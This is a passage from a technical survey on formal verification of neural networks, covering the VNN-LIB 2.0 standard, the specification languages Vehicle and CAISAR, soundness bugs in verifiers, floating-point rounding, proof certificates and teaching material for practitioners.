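Industry may not want the resulting profile, known as SONNX. Nicolas Valot of Airbus Helicopters co-wrote a 2026 paper on it, but he and his colleagues used standard ONNX for the helicopter weight estimator. They call the profile promising, but say that the machine-learning community has not widely adopted it and that its fixed algorithms would rule out adjustments that make code run faster on particular hardware. They used ONNX only to pass the trained model from the data scientists to the software engineers. For the aircraft, they copied the weights into plain arrays because they considered formats like ONNX unsuitable for decades of support. Most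 practitioners don't need to support a model for that long, so standard ONNX is probably good enough for them.

### Adoption by tool developers

Version 2.0 spread quickly among the people who build verifiers. Matthew Daggitt, a researcher at the University of Western Australia, circulated a draft in July 2025. In *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025), he said that two of his master's students were writing the standard with help from the original VNN-LIB team in Italy, and that he hoped the 2026 competition would use it. He announced the finished standard on 14 December 2025.

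Seven months later, all 24 benchmarks in the competition's regular track were available in both the new format and the old one. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of the new files and fell back to version 1.0 when they did not support a construct. This shows that benchmark proposers were willing to convert their files, but no developer had to support the new format fully to compete in the track.

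The extended track was a harder test because four of its six benchmarks, with 200 of its 245 instances, were available only in version 2.0. Two of these four involve ACAS Xu. One checks whether the output changes in a consistent direction, and the other compares networks of identical structure. α,β-CROWN had the best score on all six benchmarks, so at least the leading verifier can use the new features. Only six of the thirteen tools have a score in this track, though some of the others may not have entered. The organisers want to drop version 1.0 in 2027.

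Shared software made the change easier. Before version 2.0, the 2025 VNN-COMP website pointed entrants to two separate programs for reading VNN-LIB files, and many teams wrote their own. The new standard came with a common parser, a program that reads a query and checks that it is valid, in versions for C++, Python and Julia. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) reported that this parser ran between 2 and 1,000 times faster than the parsers in some existing verifiers. Daggitt also planned to send a team of students to help developers upgrade. Some developers still preferred their own code. The developer of Agate wrote a parser that could read "less than or equal to" and "greater than or equal to" but not "less than" or "greater than", so it would have rejected the last line of the cruise-control query.

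The standard also defines a common way to start a verifier and list the features it supports. To build its Solver Database, the VNN-LIB project uses a program that installs each registered verifier, runs its "supports" command, records the output and deletes the verifier. Anyone can then use a small Python package called vnnfilter to search for verifiers with particular features, such as support for convolutions.

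The database could save a newcomer some of the trial and error that König and colleagues went through when they compared eight verifiers. Some would remain, because the database relies on what developers declare, and a function they list can still fail, as tanh did in MN-BaB. The database's description also doesn't mention speed or success rates, so a user could find out which tools accept a network but not which are likely to prove anything about it.

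### Languages that generate queries

A practitioner should rarely need to write VNN-LIB directly. CoCoNet, which Demarchi and colleagues presented with the 2023 standard, was an early attempt to spare users from doing so. The user opens or draws a network in a graphical window, types limits for the inputs and outputs, and saves the result as VNN-LIB. Typing limits works well for three inputs but would be tedious for a picture.

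Vehicle, by Daggitt and colleagues, is a small programming language for specifications. Leaving out the declarations and with shorter names, the requirement on the car's controller looks like this:

```
scale r = foreach i . (r ! i + 4.0) / 8.0

nearRoad r = -3.25 <= r ! now <= 3.25 and
             -3.25 <= r ! before <= 3.25

steersBack r =
  let c = controller (scale r) ! velocity in
  -1.25 < c + 2 * r ! now - r ! before < 1.25

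@property
safe = forall r . nearRoad r => steersBack r
```

The exclamation mark selects one value from a list, so "r ! now" is the current sensor reading. The last line states that every pair of readings near the road leads to a safe correction. The user specifies what should be true in metres and includes the conversion to the network's units. Vehicle then calculates the two sets of inequalities for the verifier, including the 0.09375 and the 5.25, and negates the property so that the verifier can search for a counterexample. If the verifier finds one, Vehicle converts it back into metres. An engineer who knows cars but not neural networks could spot a wrong number in this specification.

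Vehicle uses the same specification for two other jobs. It can produce a loss function for TensorFlow that measures how badly a network breaks the property. Training with this loss pushes the network towards satisfying the property but does not guarantee that it will. Using one specification ensures that the team trains for the same requirement it later verifies. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the training and verification requirements have differed in published work, even for local robustness. Vehicle can also pass a verified property to Agda for the proof about the whole car. It stores a fingerprint of the network file, and the Agda proof fails if someone retrains the network without running the verifier again.

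Vehicle installs with one line in Python and has a manual and a tutorial. However, Daggitt and colleagues use it to generate queries only for the verifier Marabou, which did not enter the 2026 competition and was well behind the best tools in König and colleagues' study. Conditions must also be linear, so a user cannot multiply two inputs together. Vehicle reports which part of a specification breaks this rule, which helps because some of the examples are more than 300 lines long. Daggitt and colleagues describe their car example as a toy scenario. A real car would have far more complicated surroundings and other goals, such as reaching its destination.

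CAISAR, from the French research agency CEA, has a specification language based on WhyML, an existing language for proving programs correct, and can send the same specification to many different verifiers. According to its change log, it supports α,β-CROWN and writing properties in VNN-LIB, and its manual uses ACAS Xu and handwritten digits as examples. CAISAR does not convert between real-world units and network inputs the way Vehicle does, but it is the better choice for a practitioner who wants the strongest available verifier.

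In both languages, a specification can load a dataset and refer to every picture in it. Cordeiro and colleagues print a local robustness specification in each. The Vehicle version covers a whole dataset in about thirty lines, compared with a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for one picture. The Vehicle specification also requires every altered pixel to stay between 0 and 1, which rules out counterexamples that are not valid pictures.

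### The precedent of SMT-LIB

The designers of VNN-LIB hope to repeat the success of SMT-LIB, the common language for SMT solvers. These programs decide whether a set of formulas about numbers, arrays and similar objects can all be true at once. Demarchi and colleagues attribute much of the progress in automated reasoning to SMT-LIB and three similar collections, and to the competitions built around them. The 2022 VNN-COMP website also gave SMT-LIB as an example of how standard formats can help a field.

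A common format reduces the number of translators needed. Connecting three specification languages directly to thirteen verifiers would take 39 translators, but a common format requires only three programs that write it and thirteen that read it. Developers can also test their tools on the same problems, and someone who creates a new specification language can use every existing solver from the start. Roy and colleagues describe many tools built on SMT solvers in this way. Programmers who use the deductive verifier Dafny, for example, depend on an SMT solver but don't have to write SMT-LIB themselves.

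The comparison between VNN-LIB and SMT-LIB has limits. An SMT-LIB query contains the whole problem, while a VNN-LIB query depends on a separate network in a format without a complete definition. Roy and colleagues kept the network separate so that people can verify the same file they deploy. The evidence for SMT-LIB's effect is also mostly the judgement of researchers in neighbouring fields, and the format's contribution is hard to separate from that of the competitions. This evidence supports a benefit to people who build tools. Any benefit to ordinary programmers came later, through products such as Dafny, which most programmers still do not use.

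VNN-LIB seems to be at the earlier of these stages. The known adopters of version 2.0 develop verifiers or propose benchmarks, and many do both. The very positive feedback that Roy and colleagues report came from the verification community. No published evidence shows machine-learning practitioners writing VNN-LIB queries, or using Vehicle or CAISAR in their regular work. The Airbus team did use bound propagation on a model meant for real aircraft, but it ran auto_LiRPA to calculate ranges, which does not require a VNN-LIB file.

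This is weak evidence that practitioners have rejected the format, since it is only a year old and they were never meant to write it by hand. They would use it through a convenient tool, and the existing tools are research projects with few documented users. The most useful next step for them is probably a Python function that takes a PyTorch model, a dataset and a requirement in ordinary units, and generates the queries for any verifier. The new standard makes such a function easier to build, and AI agents may be able to write some of the specifications.

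Better tools would help most where someone already knows what the network must do, as with the car or the cruise control. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle is not easy to apply to vision and language because these fields lack clear criteria for a correct answer.

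## Can a verdict be trusted for the model that is deployed?

Even if a practitioner has stated the right property, a verdict of "holds" can be wrong about the deployed model for two reasons. The verifier may contain a bug that makes the verdict false. Or the verdict may be true of the network in the ONNX file but false of the program that runs in the product, because that program rounds its numbers or adds them in a different order.

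### Why false proofs go unnoticed

Bound propagation is mathematically sound, but a verifier is a large program, and a bug in it can make the computed bounds too narrow. A user can catch a false "violated" verdict by running the network on the counterexample, but a false "holds" verdict is harder to catch because it comes with no input to test.

The competition has the same difficulty, since nobody knows the right answer to most of its instances beforehand. When tools disagree, the organisers require a valid counterexample from any tool that reports a violation. If no tool can produce one, the "holds" verdict stands. In 2023, Marabou reported that the property held in every instance of the vision-transformer benchmark, and no other entrant found a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that those verdicts were later found to be unsound because of a problem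 with an external solver. ACT's perfect result on that benchmark in 2026 calls for the same caution.

### Hidden counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark to catch false proofs. They trained networks that each contain known counterexamples too hard for a verifier's initial attack to find. The verifier then has to attempt a proof, and any proof it reports must be false.

To plant a counterexample, the researchers took a random input and changed every value in it by at least 98% of the permitted amount. They then trained the network towards two conflicting goals. One part of the loss pushed the network to misclassify the planted input, but only by a small margin, because a large margin would have made the input easier to find. The other part was adversarial training, which searches for altered inputs that fool the network and trains it to classify them correctly. Fixing one altered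 input tended to break others, so the training kept reusing those found in the last 300 rounds.

Researchers planted ten counterexamples in each of 26 small networks, then attacked each network from 1,000 random starting points, with 5,000 steps each, and with a second set of attacks. They discarded every counterexample that these attacks found, which left 206 of the 260. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted counterexamples were, on average, less than a thousandth of a unit from inputs that the network classified correctly.

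The benchmark exposed false proofs by three of the four verifiers tested. When splitting on neurons, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT "proved" all ten false properties in two of the networks with average pooling, which slides a window across an image and averages each patch. The fault was in auto_LiRPA, the library that both tools use to compute bounds. It computed them as if the window always moved by its own width, so it gave wrong bounds, without warning, when the window moved any other distance. The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 false properties of tanh networks and vision transformers. Its developers suspected the connection to the solver Gurobi, but nobody has identified the cause. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false proofs, though neither could read the vision transformers.

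The developers of auto_LiRPA have fixed the bug, but the release on PyPI predates the fix, so someone who installs the library from there may still have it. A practitioner who replaced max pooling with average pooling to make a classifier easier to verify could have encountered this bug. Running a second tool might not have revealed it, because α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared the faulty code. Matching verdicts from two tools are stronger evidence when the tools compute their bounds with different software.

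No tool reported a false proof on any of the 137 instances that involve the more common designs, ReLU networks with only convolutional and fully connected layers.

### Networks with known answers

Another way to test a verifier is to build networks whose robustness follows from a short mathematical argument. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built 225 test instances this way, using nine kinds of construction.

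One construction uses pairs of neurons that receive the same quantity s but add different constants, b and c, with b larger than c. The score of the correct class is a positive number Γ plus an average of terms of the form

ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c),

and every other class scores 0. ReLU never decreases, so no term can be negative, and the correct class always leads by at least Γ. A verifier can easily miss this if it uses intervals, which lose the link between the two ReLUs and can give their difference a negative lower limit.

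A second construction calculates the smallest change to an input that would alter the network's answer and sets ε just below it, so the property holds by only a small margin.

Every property in the set holds, so the correct verdict is always "holds". Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on a CPU with a limit of ten minutes per instance:

| Tool | Proved | Wrongly reported a violation | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
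|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Eight of the 773 definite verdicts (about 1%) were wrong, all of them false alarms. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances, for instance when ε was 99.9% of the smallest change that matters. The labels for the 22 networks built from polynomials are less certain, because a numerical search rather than a proof ruled out counterexamples.

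This set could not reveal cases where a verifier wrongly reports that a property holds, so they also tested networks with ε just above the smallest harmful change. One popular verifier, which the paper does not name, claimed to have proved properties that were false. A robustness query for a ten-class classifier checks whether any of the nine wrong classes can win, and the verifier should report that the property holds only if none can. The bug was in how the verifier handled this "or". In one preliminary step, it checked the alternatives in turn but kept only the last result. If a picture of a cat could be misclassified as a dog but not as a truck, and "truck" was checked last, the verifier would report that the classifier was robust. The developers have accepted a fix.

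### Wrong results in the competition

Ladner and colleagues report how many penalties each tool received in the regular track of the 2026 competition. A tool can be penalized for a wrong verdict, or for a correct "violated" verdict without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Penalties | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 in text classification |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Text classification (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
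| nnenum | 58 | Text classification (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Logic formulas |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | Logic formulas |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools had no penalties, including Vibecheck, which an AI agent wrote.

Most of Agate's verdicts were probably right, despite its large penalty total. Its developer calls it an early implementation and says a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out. That fits the results on the text benchmark, where Agate received 661 penalties and the best tools found 662 genuine counterexamples. The published count combines invalid counterexamples, which are a nuisance to practitioners, with false proofs, which could be dangerous.

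A low penalty count does not prove that a tool is sound either. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the worst outputs, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox earned points for them on 204 instances and received only two penalties in total. The competition can penalise a false "holds" only when somebody produces a counterexample, so a tool that guesses well can score almost as high as one that proves its verdicts.

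Benchmarks with known answers make guessing riskier. The "logic formulas" benchmark encodes 100 logic puzzles as ReLU networks, half with a solution and half without. Kaulen and colleagues report that SoundnessBench joined the competition in 2025 with a set of properties that were all false. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed SoundnessBench, and their tool's only penalty in 2026 came from it. The organisers plan to look into scoring tools directly against known answers where these exist.

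### Rounding and the running program

Even a correct verifier can give a verdict that does not hold for the deployed model. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to a fixed number of digits.

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can be wrong on a device that rounds. Suppose two devices keep three significant digits and calculate the score for "stop sign" as 100 + 0.4 − 100, which is exactly 0.4. The first device works from left to right, so it rounds 100.4 to 100, subtracts 100 and gets 0. The second subtracts first and gets 0.4. If the competing class has a score of 0.2, the first device rejects "stop sign" and the second accepts it. A verifier using exact arithmetic would prove that "stop sign" wins, which is false on the first device.

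Real networks usually run with about seven significant digits, so the errors are much smaller, but they can still reverse a comparison. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that divides x by |x| + 1. In exact arithmetic, a larger x always gives a larger result. In 32-bit arithmetic, x = 15 gives 0.9375, while x = 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. The second result is too small because rounding makes its divisor, |x| + 1, slightly too large.

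The same ONNX file can give slightly different outputs on two machines, because the format does not fix the order of operations and software libraries use different shortcuts for convolutions. A query in VNN-LIB 2.0 can specify 32-bit numbers, but doing so does not fix the order of additions. Some hardware uses only 16 or 8 bits per number. Converting a model to such a format changes its weights, so a proof about the original weights is not guaranteed to hold for the new ones.

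Manino and colleagues' work gives a rough idea of how often rounding matters. They translated two of the competition's older benchmarks into C, the language of much embedded software, and reran the counterexamples that verifiers had found. For 2 of the 208 violated properties, none of the counterexamples worked in the C version. That is only about one per cent, but these were ordinary counterexamples from small networks. An attacker who knew the device's arithmetic could search specifically for inputs where rounding changes the result.

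A team can guard against rounding errors by proving a stronger property. If rounding can change each score by at most e, it can reduce the lead of the correct class by at most 2e, so a proof that the lead always exceeds 2e also covers the rounded network. A reliable value for e is hard to find because it depends on the hardware and the order of operations. An easier check is to run a few thousand inputs through both the ONNX file and the deployed program and compare the outputs. This would expose a faulty export or a missing preprocessing step, though it could miss a rare rounding problem.

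A verifier's own calculations can also contain rounding errors. α,β-CROWN's bounds contain them because it works in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for these errors when it runs on a CPU.

### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also caused a problem for the competition. Until 2026, the organisers accepted a counterexample that met the query's conditions to within a small tolerance, to allow for differences between programs. But the tolerance changed the question the tools had to answer.

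For inputs from 0 to 1, a network that returns its input unchanged always satisfies the property that its output is at most 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001, however, a tool could submit the input 1.00005 as a counterexample, because it gives an output above 1. If another tool proved the property, the organisers would have to accept both answers.

Under the 2026 rule, the input must satisfy the query exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input on a CPU, using fixed software versions. If the output breaks the property with no error allowed, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof can lose points. If the output breaks the property only when an error of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result does not count against other tools. The organisers kept the second category because a genuine counterexample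 close to the limit may come out slightly differently in their reference software.

The rule makes the scoring consistent, but it does not guarantee the same result on another machine. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference software also rounds, and that borderline cases may change with the details of the calculation. A practitioner who receives a counterexample should therefore run it in the deployed program before acting on it.

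### Verifying the code itself

One response is to verify the program that will run. General software verifiers can check C code against the exact rules of floating-point arithmetic, and engineers already use them to find bugs in industrial software. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 short C programs with known answers. The programs range from a single activation function or layer to a whole network with up to 170,000 parameters.

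Each tool had 15 minutes of CPU time per program. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but it also gave 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. The researchers all help develop ESBMC, though they ran it with its existing competition settings. Of the 225 wrong verdicts, 215 were false alarms. The other ten, all from a tool called PeSCo, were "safe" verdicts on unsafe programs.

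The tools did much worse on larger programs. The average tool solved 42% of the programs with individual layers, but under 10% in every category of complete networks. One set of 296 programs came from the neural network competition and used networks with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. CBMC solved 80 of these programs, and no other tool solved any. These networks are far smaller than the image classifiers that network verifiers can handle. For now, teams can verify the real code of only very small networks, so a proof about a useful network applies to an idealised version of it.

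The benchmark has already improved the tools. The 2023 version of ESBMC gave 295 wrong verdicts because of a mistake in an unrelated part of its code, which nobody noticed until the first NeuroCodeBench appeared. The 2024 version gave none. In 2025 ESBMC solved more programs but gave ten wrong verdicts, and in 2026 it gave none but solved only 114 programs.

### Proofs that a small program can check

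To guard against bugs in a verifier, researchers can have it output its proof as a certificate, which a much smaller program checks. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that only the checker then needs to be reliable. A "violated" verdict already works this way, because the counterexample serves as the certificate.

A certificate for a "holds" verdict records the steps of the proof. The earlier proof showed that ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) is at most 0.6 when x lies between 0 and 1. Its certificate would list the split at x = 0.5 and the inequalities that rule out a larger value in each half. The checker confirms that the two halves cover every input and that the arithmetic is right.

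In a larger network, each case may involve thousands of linear conditions. The certificate lists a multiplier for each condition, chosen so that the multiplied conditions add up to an impossible statement, such as 0.5 ≥ 0.6. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the conditions have no common solution. Finding them can take a verifier hours, but checking them requires only multiplication and addition.

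Marabou can produce certificates of this kind for several activation functions made of straight-line pieces, such as ReLU. The first checker for these certificates was built into Marabou itself. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a later checker, the first for neural networks that has itself been proved correct. According to the same paper, verifying a mature network verifier directly is close to infeasible, because such a tool is a complex library that runs on several platforms.

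Davis and colleagues used Dafny to prove part of the verifier VERAPAK correct. The proof covers only the part that divides up regions, and assumes that the tools VERAPAK calls to examine each region are correct. They also modelled the algorithm with real numbers, because floating-point arithmetic made the proofs too slow. This leaves the same gap between exact and rounded arithmetic as in a verifier's proof about a network. They test the Python code on large numbers of generated inputs to check that it behaves like the model.

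Proof certificates take a lot of computing resources because they tend to be extremely large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing facts that a proof does not need. The best method reduced proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, but made verification 7% to 20% slower. That slowdown comes only from shrinking the proof, and recording the proof takes additional time.

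Many verifiers also use techniques that certificates do not yet cover, such as abstraction, which replaces the network with a simpler one that allows every output the original allows, and possibly more. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a two-part certificate, with one part for the property of the simpler network and one for the link between the two networks, but presents this as work in progress. The competition's organisers describe mandatory certificates for "holds" verdicts as a longer-term goal.

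ACT already uses a less ambitious check, which runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether every value falls within the computed bounds. A value outside the bounds proves the verifier has a bug, but passing the check does not rule one out. Even with this check, ACT received ten penalties in 2026.

Neither remedy guarantees that the verdict holds for the deployed program. A valid certificate applies only to the network that the verifier read, under the checker's assumptions about arithmetic.

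### Is distrust a reason for non-use?

There is no good evidence that practitioners avoid verifiers because they distrust the verdicts. Davis et al., Troxell et al. and Zhou et al. all argue that wrong verdicts could endanger safety-critical systems, but they support this with bugs and reasoning, not with reports from users who stopped using a tool. In the interview studies on attacks, few of the data scientists and developers had got far enough with any defence to receive a verdict they could distrust.

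Some distrust of a verdict is justified, but how much depends on the tool, the network and the stakes. For a ReLU classifier with common layers, a current version of a leading verifier is unlikely to report a false proof, and the choice of property is probably a bigger source of error. A verdict is less trustworthy if the network has an unusual layer, the tool is a prototype, or the property holds only by a tiny margin.

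Wrong verdicts matter most to teams that have to convince someone else. An aircraft manufacturer may need to show a regulator why it relies on a particular tool, and a certificate from an independent checker would help. An occasional wrong verdict among hundreds would hardly change the result for a team that only wants to compare two versions of an image classifier.

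## Do documentation, teaching and clearer output raise use?

Few practitioners get far enough with a verifier to worry about whether its verdict is right. Better teaching material could help more of them get that far, and developers have published a good deal of it since 2023. It is harder to tell whether it leads people to use a verifier at work. A student may understand what a verifier does but be unable to set up a correct query, and an engineer who gets every exercise right may still not use the tool afterwards.

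### What a learner can find

In January 2026, the competition's organisers ran a half-day lab in Singapore at AAAI, a large AI conference. They advertised it to "the Broader AI Community" as well as to people who enter tools or propose benchmarks. The programme on the VNN-COMP website lists two hours of talks and questions about verification, the competition and its file formats, followed by a 90-minute practical part. This opened with a 15-minute demonstration of how to run verifiers on competition benchmarks, with a notebook that participants could open in a browser. The next hour covered how to propose a benchmark, how to enter a tool and how the organisers run the evaluation. A PyTorch user who wanted to check a model from work would have found the demonstration useful, along with the part of the half-hour on benchmarks that explained how to make ONNX and VNN-LIB files.

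Other courses assume even more interest in formal methods. In *The Vehicle Tutorial*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2023) list three places where they taught their specification language, Vehicle, that year: a workshop on formal methods for autonomous systems, a summer school and a conference on functional programming. Vehicle's *Introduction* describes it as "a higher-order specification language with dependent types", which would mean little to most data scientists. The practical demands are lighter, since a learner can install Vehicle and the verifier Marabou with one command each and needs the proof assistant Agda only after the first three chapters. Among surveys of the field, the introduction cites Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), which appeared in a series on programming languages.

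The tutorial by Li and colleagues is written for control engineers. It starts from questions they already ask, such as which states a system can reach in one step, and shows how to pose each one in α,β-CROWN. A session at the 2026 American Control Conference covered the same material, with demonstrations that participants could adapt to their own tasks. NNV's *Conference Tutorials* include a similar course from 2025 for people who work on medical images. It covers image classifiers and networks that mark out regions of a scan, under image changes such as noise and altered brightness. MathWorks' *AI Verification Workshop* uses aerospace examples and starts with a search for adversarial examples, then introduces proofs.

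Most of these courses are therefore for people who already know formal methods or who build systems where a failure could hurt someone. The second group has the best reasons to want a proof, so starting with them makes sense. But the freelancers and data scientists who told interviewers they had learned about attacks from podcasts and research papers would be unlikely to come across these courses.

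### Three tools from a learner's side

Learners next turn to the documentation, which differs on basic points among three well-known tools. α,β-CROWN relies on the library auto_LiRPA, whose installation page lists recent versions of Python and PyTorch. The installation guide for NNV lists MATLAB and nine add-on toolboxes. Marabou has a Python version called Maraboupy, with its own documentation. The table compares the three tools' installation and introductory examples.

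| | α,β-CROWN | NNV | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Python 3.11 and PyTorch 2.0 or later; download auto_LiRPA's source code and install it with pip | MATLAB 2023a or later with nine toolboxes; download the source code and several other projects | One pip command, or compile the source code |
| Network in the example | A PyTorch model defined in the same script | A small network with three inputs | An ONNX file supplied with the tool |
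| What the user writes | The condition that should hold | The unsafe outputs | The conditions for a counterexample |
| Possible results | "verified", "falsified", "unknown" | 1 (safe), 0 (unsafe), 2 (unknown) | "UNSAT", "SAT" |

α,β-CROWN's example is the easiest to adapt to a model of one's own. Li and colleagues define a small PyTorch network that predicts a system's next state, let the starting state vary from −1 to 1, and ask for limits on the result. The whole script is about 50 lines long. A PyTorch user could substitute another model without exporting it to ONNX or writing any VNN-LIB. To check a property, the user writes the condition that should hold and the tool looks for violations, so there is no need to work out the opposite of the requirement by hand.

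NNV gives more help with installation. According to the developers' summary of version 3.0, it now has a diagnostic program that checks for the other software it needs. NNV's *Quick Start* provides one script that tests the installation and another that runs a complete verification. It says that a first result takes less than five minutes, which does not include getting MATLAB and the toolboxes. Learners can run the tutorials in MATLAB's online version, but the developers warn that copying the folder may take between 15 minutes and a couple of hours.

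Marabou is the quickest to install, but its documentation is dated. Marabou's documentation (2020) lists a troubleshooting page and examples for several file formats. In the ONNX example, Marabou loads a network that approximates two simple formulas, and a learner can load a different network by changing the file name. *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop on logical methods, links to this documentation and labels it "outdated". The slides' installation steps are for Linux users.

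An accurate list of supported layers could spare a newcomer hours of failed attempts. NNV's *Supported Architectures & Layers* counts 48 layer types and compares the tool with 13 others. Its summary includes vision transformers among the networks NNV can verify, but its detailed list has no layer for attention, which these networks depend on and NNV cannot yet handle. Someone who relied on the summary could spend a day converting a vision transformer that NNV cannot verify.

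pyNeVer's *Command-line interface*, the documentation of a smaller Python tool, handles this better. It explains that pyNeVer can convert many kinds of layer but can verify only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. The distinction matters because a learner who has just loaded a model without an error will naturally assume that the tool can verify it.

Learners also need to know what to do when the result is "unknown". In the α,β-CROWN and NNV examples, a single code comment explains the results. NNV's home page example uses an approximate method, so "unknown" may only mean that the method's bounds were too loose. One more line could suggest trying NNV's exact method next. Nobody seems to have tested whether such additions would keep people from giving up.

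### Teaching master's students at Heriot-Watt

*Neural Network Verification for the Masses (of AI graduates)* (Komendantskaya, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to a report on teaching verification to future practitioners. Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh had opened more than a dozen master's degrees in AI and robotics that did not routinely cover verification. A growing number of students still chose it for their dissertations, so the university set up a lab with seminars and reading groups to support them. Like machine-learning practitioners, these students knew Python and could train a network but had little background in formal methods.

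The paper compares three ways to verify a network with a single neuron. The researchers trained it to compute the logical "and" of two inputs, A and B, which should be 1 only when both inputs are 1. With the weights rounded, the trained network returns 1 when

0.194A + 0.195B − 0.184 ≥ 0,

and 0 otherwise. The property to prove is that it returns 1 whenever both inputs are close to 1. In the first version, "close" means between 0.7 and 1.5.

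The first route uses Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver that students can call from Python. They have to learn to write conditions for Z3, but most have met the necessary logic in other courses. Komendantskaya and colleagues considered this the most accessible route and planned exercises based on it for a course in 2019–20. Its weakness is that Z3 has no access to the internals of a network written in Python, so Z3 generates points from a grid and the Python program runs the network on each. To turn these tests into a proof, the student has to show on paper that no counterexample lies between the grid points.

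The grid in the paper's own code stops at 0.95, so the program tests only six values of each input, or 36 points in all, and nothing between 0.95 and 1.5. The conclusion is still correct because both weights are positive, which makes the worst case the corner where both inputs are 0.7, and the sum there is still positive, at about 0.09. But a student who copied the code for a more complex network would get no warning that most of the region was untested.

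The property also misses a fault in the network. For the inputs (1, 0), the sum is 0.194 − 0.184 = 0.01, so the network returns 1 when it should return 0, and it makes the same mistake for (0, 1). The trained network therefore computes "or" instead of "and", but the property is still true because it covers only inputs where both values are high. This would make a good classroom exercise because it shows that a correct proof can leave an obvious fault undetected.

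Moving numbers between Z3 and Python also caused trouble. When the researchers set Z3 to give 10 decimal places instead of 20, the program stopped with a message that it could not convert "0.9500000000?" to a number. Z3 adds the question mark when it has cut off some digits, but this is not in the error message. For dissertations, students could work with DLV, a research program that verifies much larger networks in a similar way. Komendantskaya and colleagues thought DLV suited strong students but that an average student might soon be discouraged by having to debug its code.

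The second route uses the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. The student defines the network in Coq and proves statements about it directly, with no grid and no paper proof. But the student has to learn an unfamiliar language and the logic and type theory behind it. The researchers judged this unrealistic for a class or project unless Coq became a compulsory part of AI degrees. Real numbers are awkward to use in Coq, so the researchers worked with fractions.

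They also tried to compute the network's output at (1, 1), but Coq returned a few hundred lines of unfinished calculation instead of a number. The cause was probably the command "Qed", which ends the network's definition in their printed code and hides its contents from later calculations. Ending it with "Defined" would have left the contents visible and most likely produced the answer, but they took the problem as a limitation of Coq. A master's student could lose a week to a mistake that even researchers who work with these tools can miss.

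The third route is F*, a programming language from Microsoft that looks much like Coq but handles real numbers easily and passes much of the proof work to Z3. In F*, the researchers stated the property for all real inputs within 0.3 of 1, and Z3 proved it automatically. They saw promise in such languages for teaching, but they report no experience of students using F*. Students would still have to learn a new style of programming.

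These are mostly the teachers' own judgements, based on one toy example. The teachers don't report marks, how many students finished or what graduates did later. The choice of routes is also out of date, because a student can now pass a PyTorch model straight to α,β-CROWN. The finding most likely to hold is that students can start sooner if they don't have to leave Python. Komendantskaya later helped write the Vehicle tutorial, and Vehicle removes some of the problems she had described, such as translating numbers by hand.

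### Explaining a counterexample at Bosch

The evidence on clearer output is firmer, although it comes from car engineers and a different kind of verification. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) first surveyed 41 engineers at Bosch, all with at least some experience of formal methods. Eighteen found formal notation hard to understand and 14 found it easy. Even among the 11 who rated themselves as experts, five found it hard and three found it easy. One systems engineer, who had learned the notation on the job without being taught it, remarked that "a real introduction might have turned out helpful".

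Thirteen engineers then took part in an experiment with a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible sequences of states for one that breaks a specification. Here it checked whether meeting the requirements for a system's components ensured that the whole system would meet its own. In an airbag system, for example, one component has to turn signals from four sensors into a collision warning, and another has to fire the airbag when it receives the warning. If these two requirements do not guarantee that the airbag fires when it should, the model checker reports the conflict.

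The engineers first worked on the airbag system using the model checker's raw output, a long logical formula followed by a list of variables and their values in each state. They then watched a video about a program that explains such results, and within 15 days used its explanation to work on a second case, an electronic power-steering system. The explanation listed the components involved, restated the conflicting requirements in nearly ordinary English, and showed which variable had the wrong value and what it should have been.

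| Result, out of 13 engineers | Raw output | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Found the output easy to understand | 6 | 12 |
| Identified both faulty components | 8 | 10 |
| Identified all the faulty specifications | 4 | 9 |
| Gave the correct reason for the conflict | 4 | 11 |
| Proposed a correct fix | 4 | 9 |
| Agreed that such output saves time | 6 | 13 |

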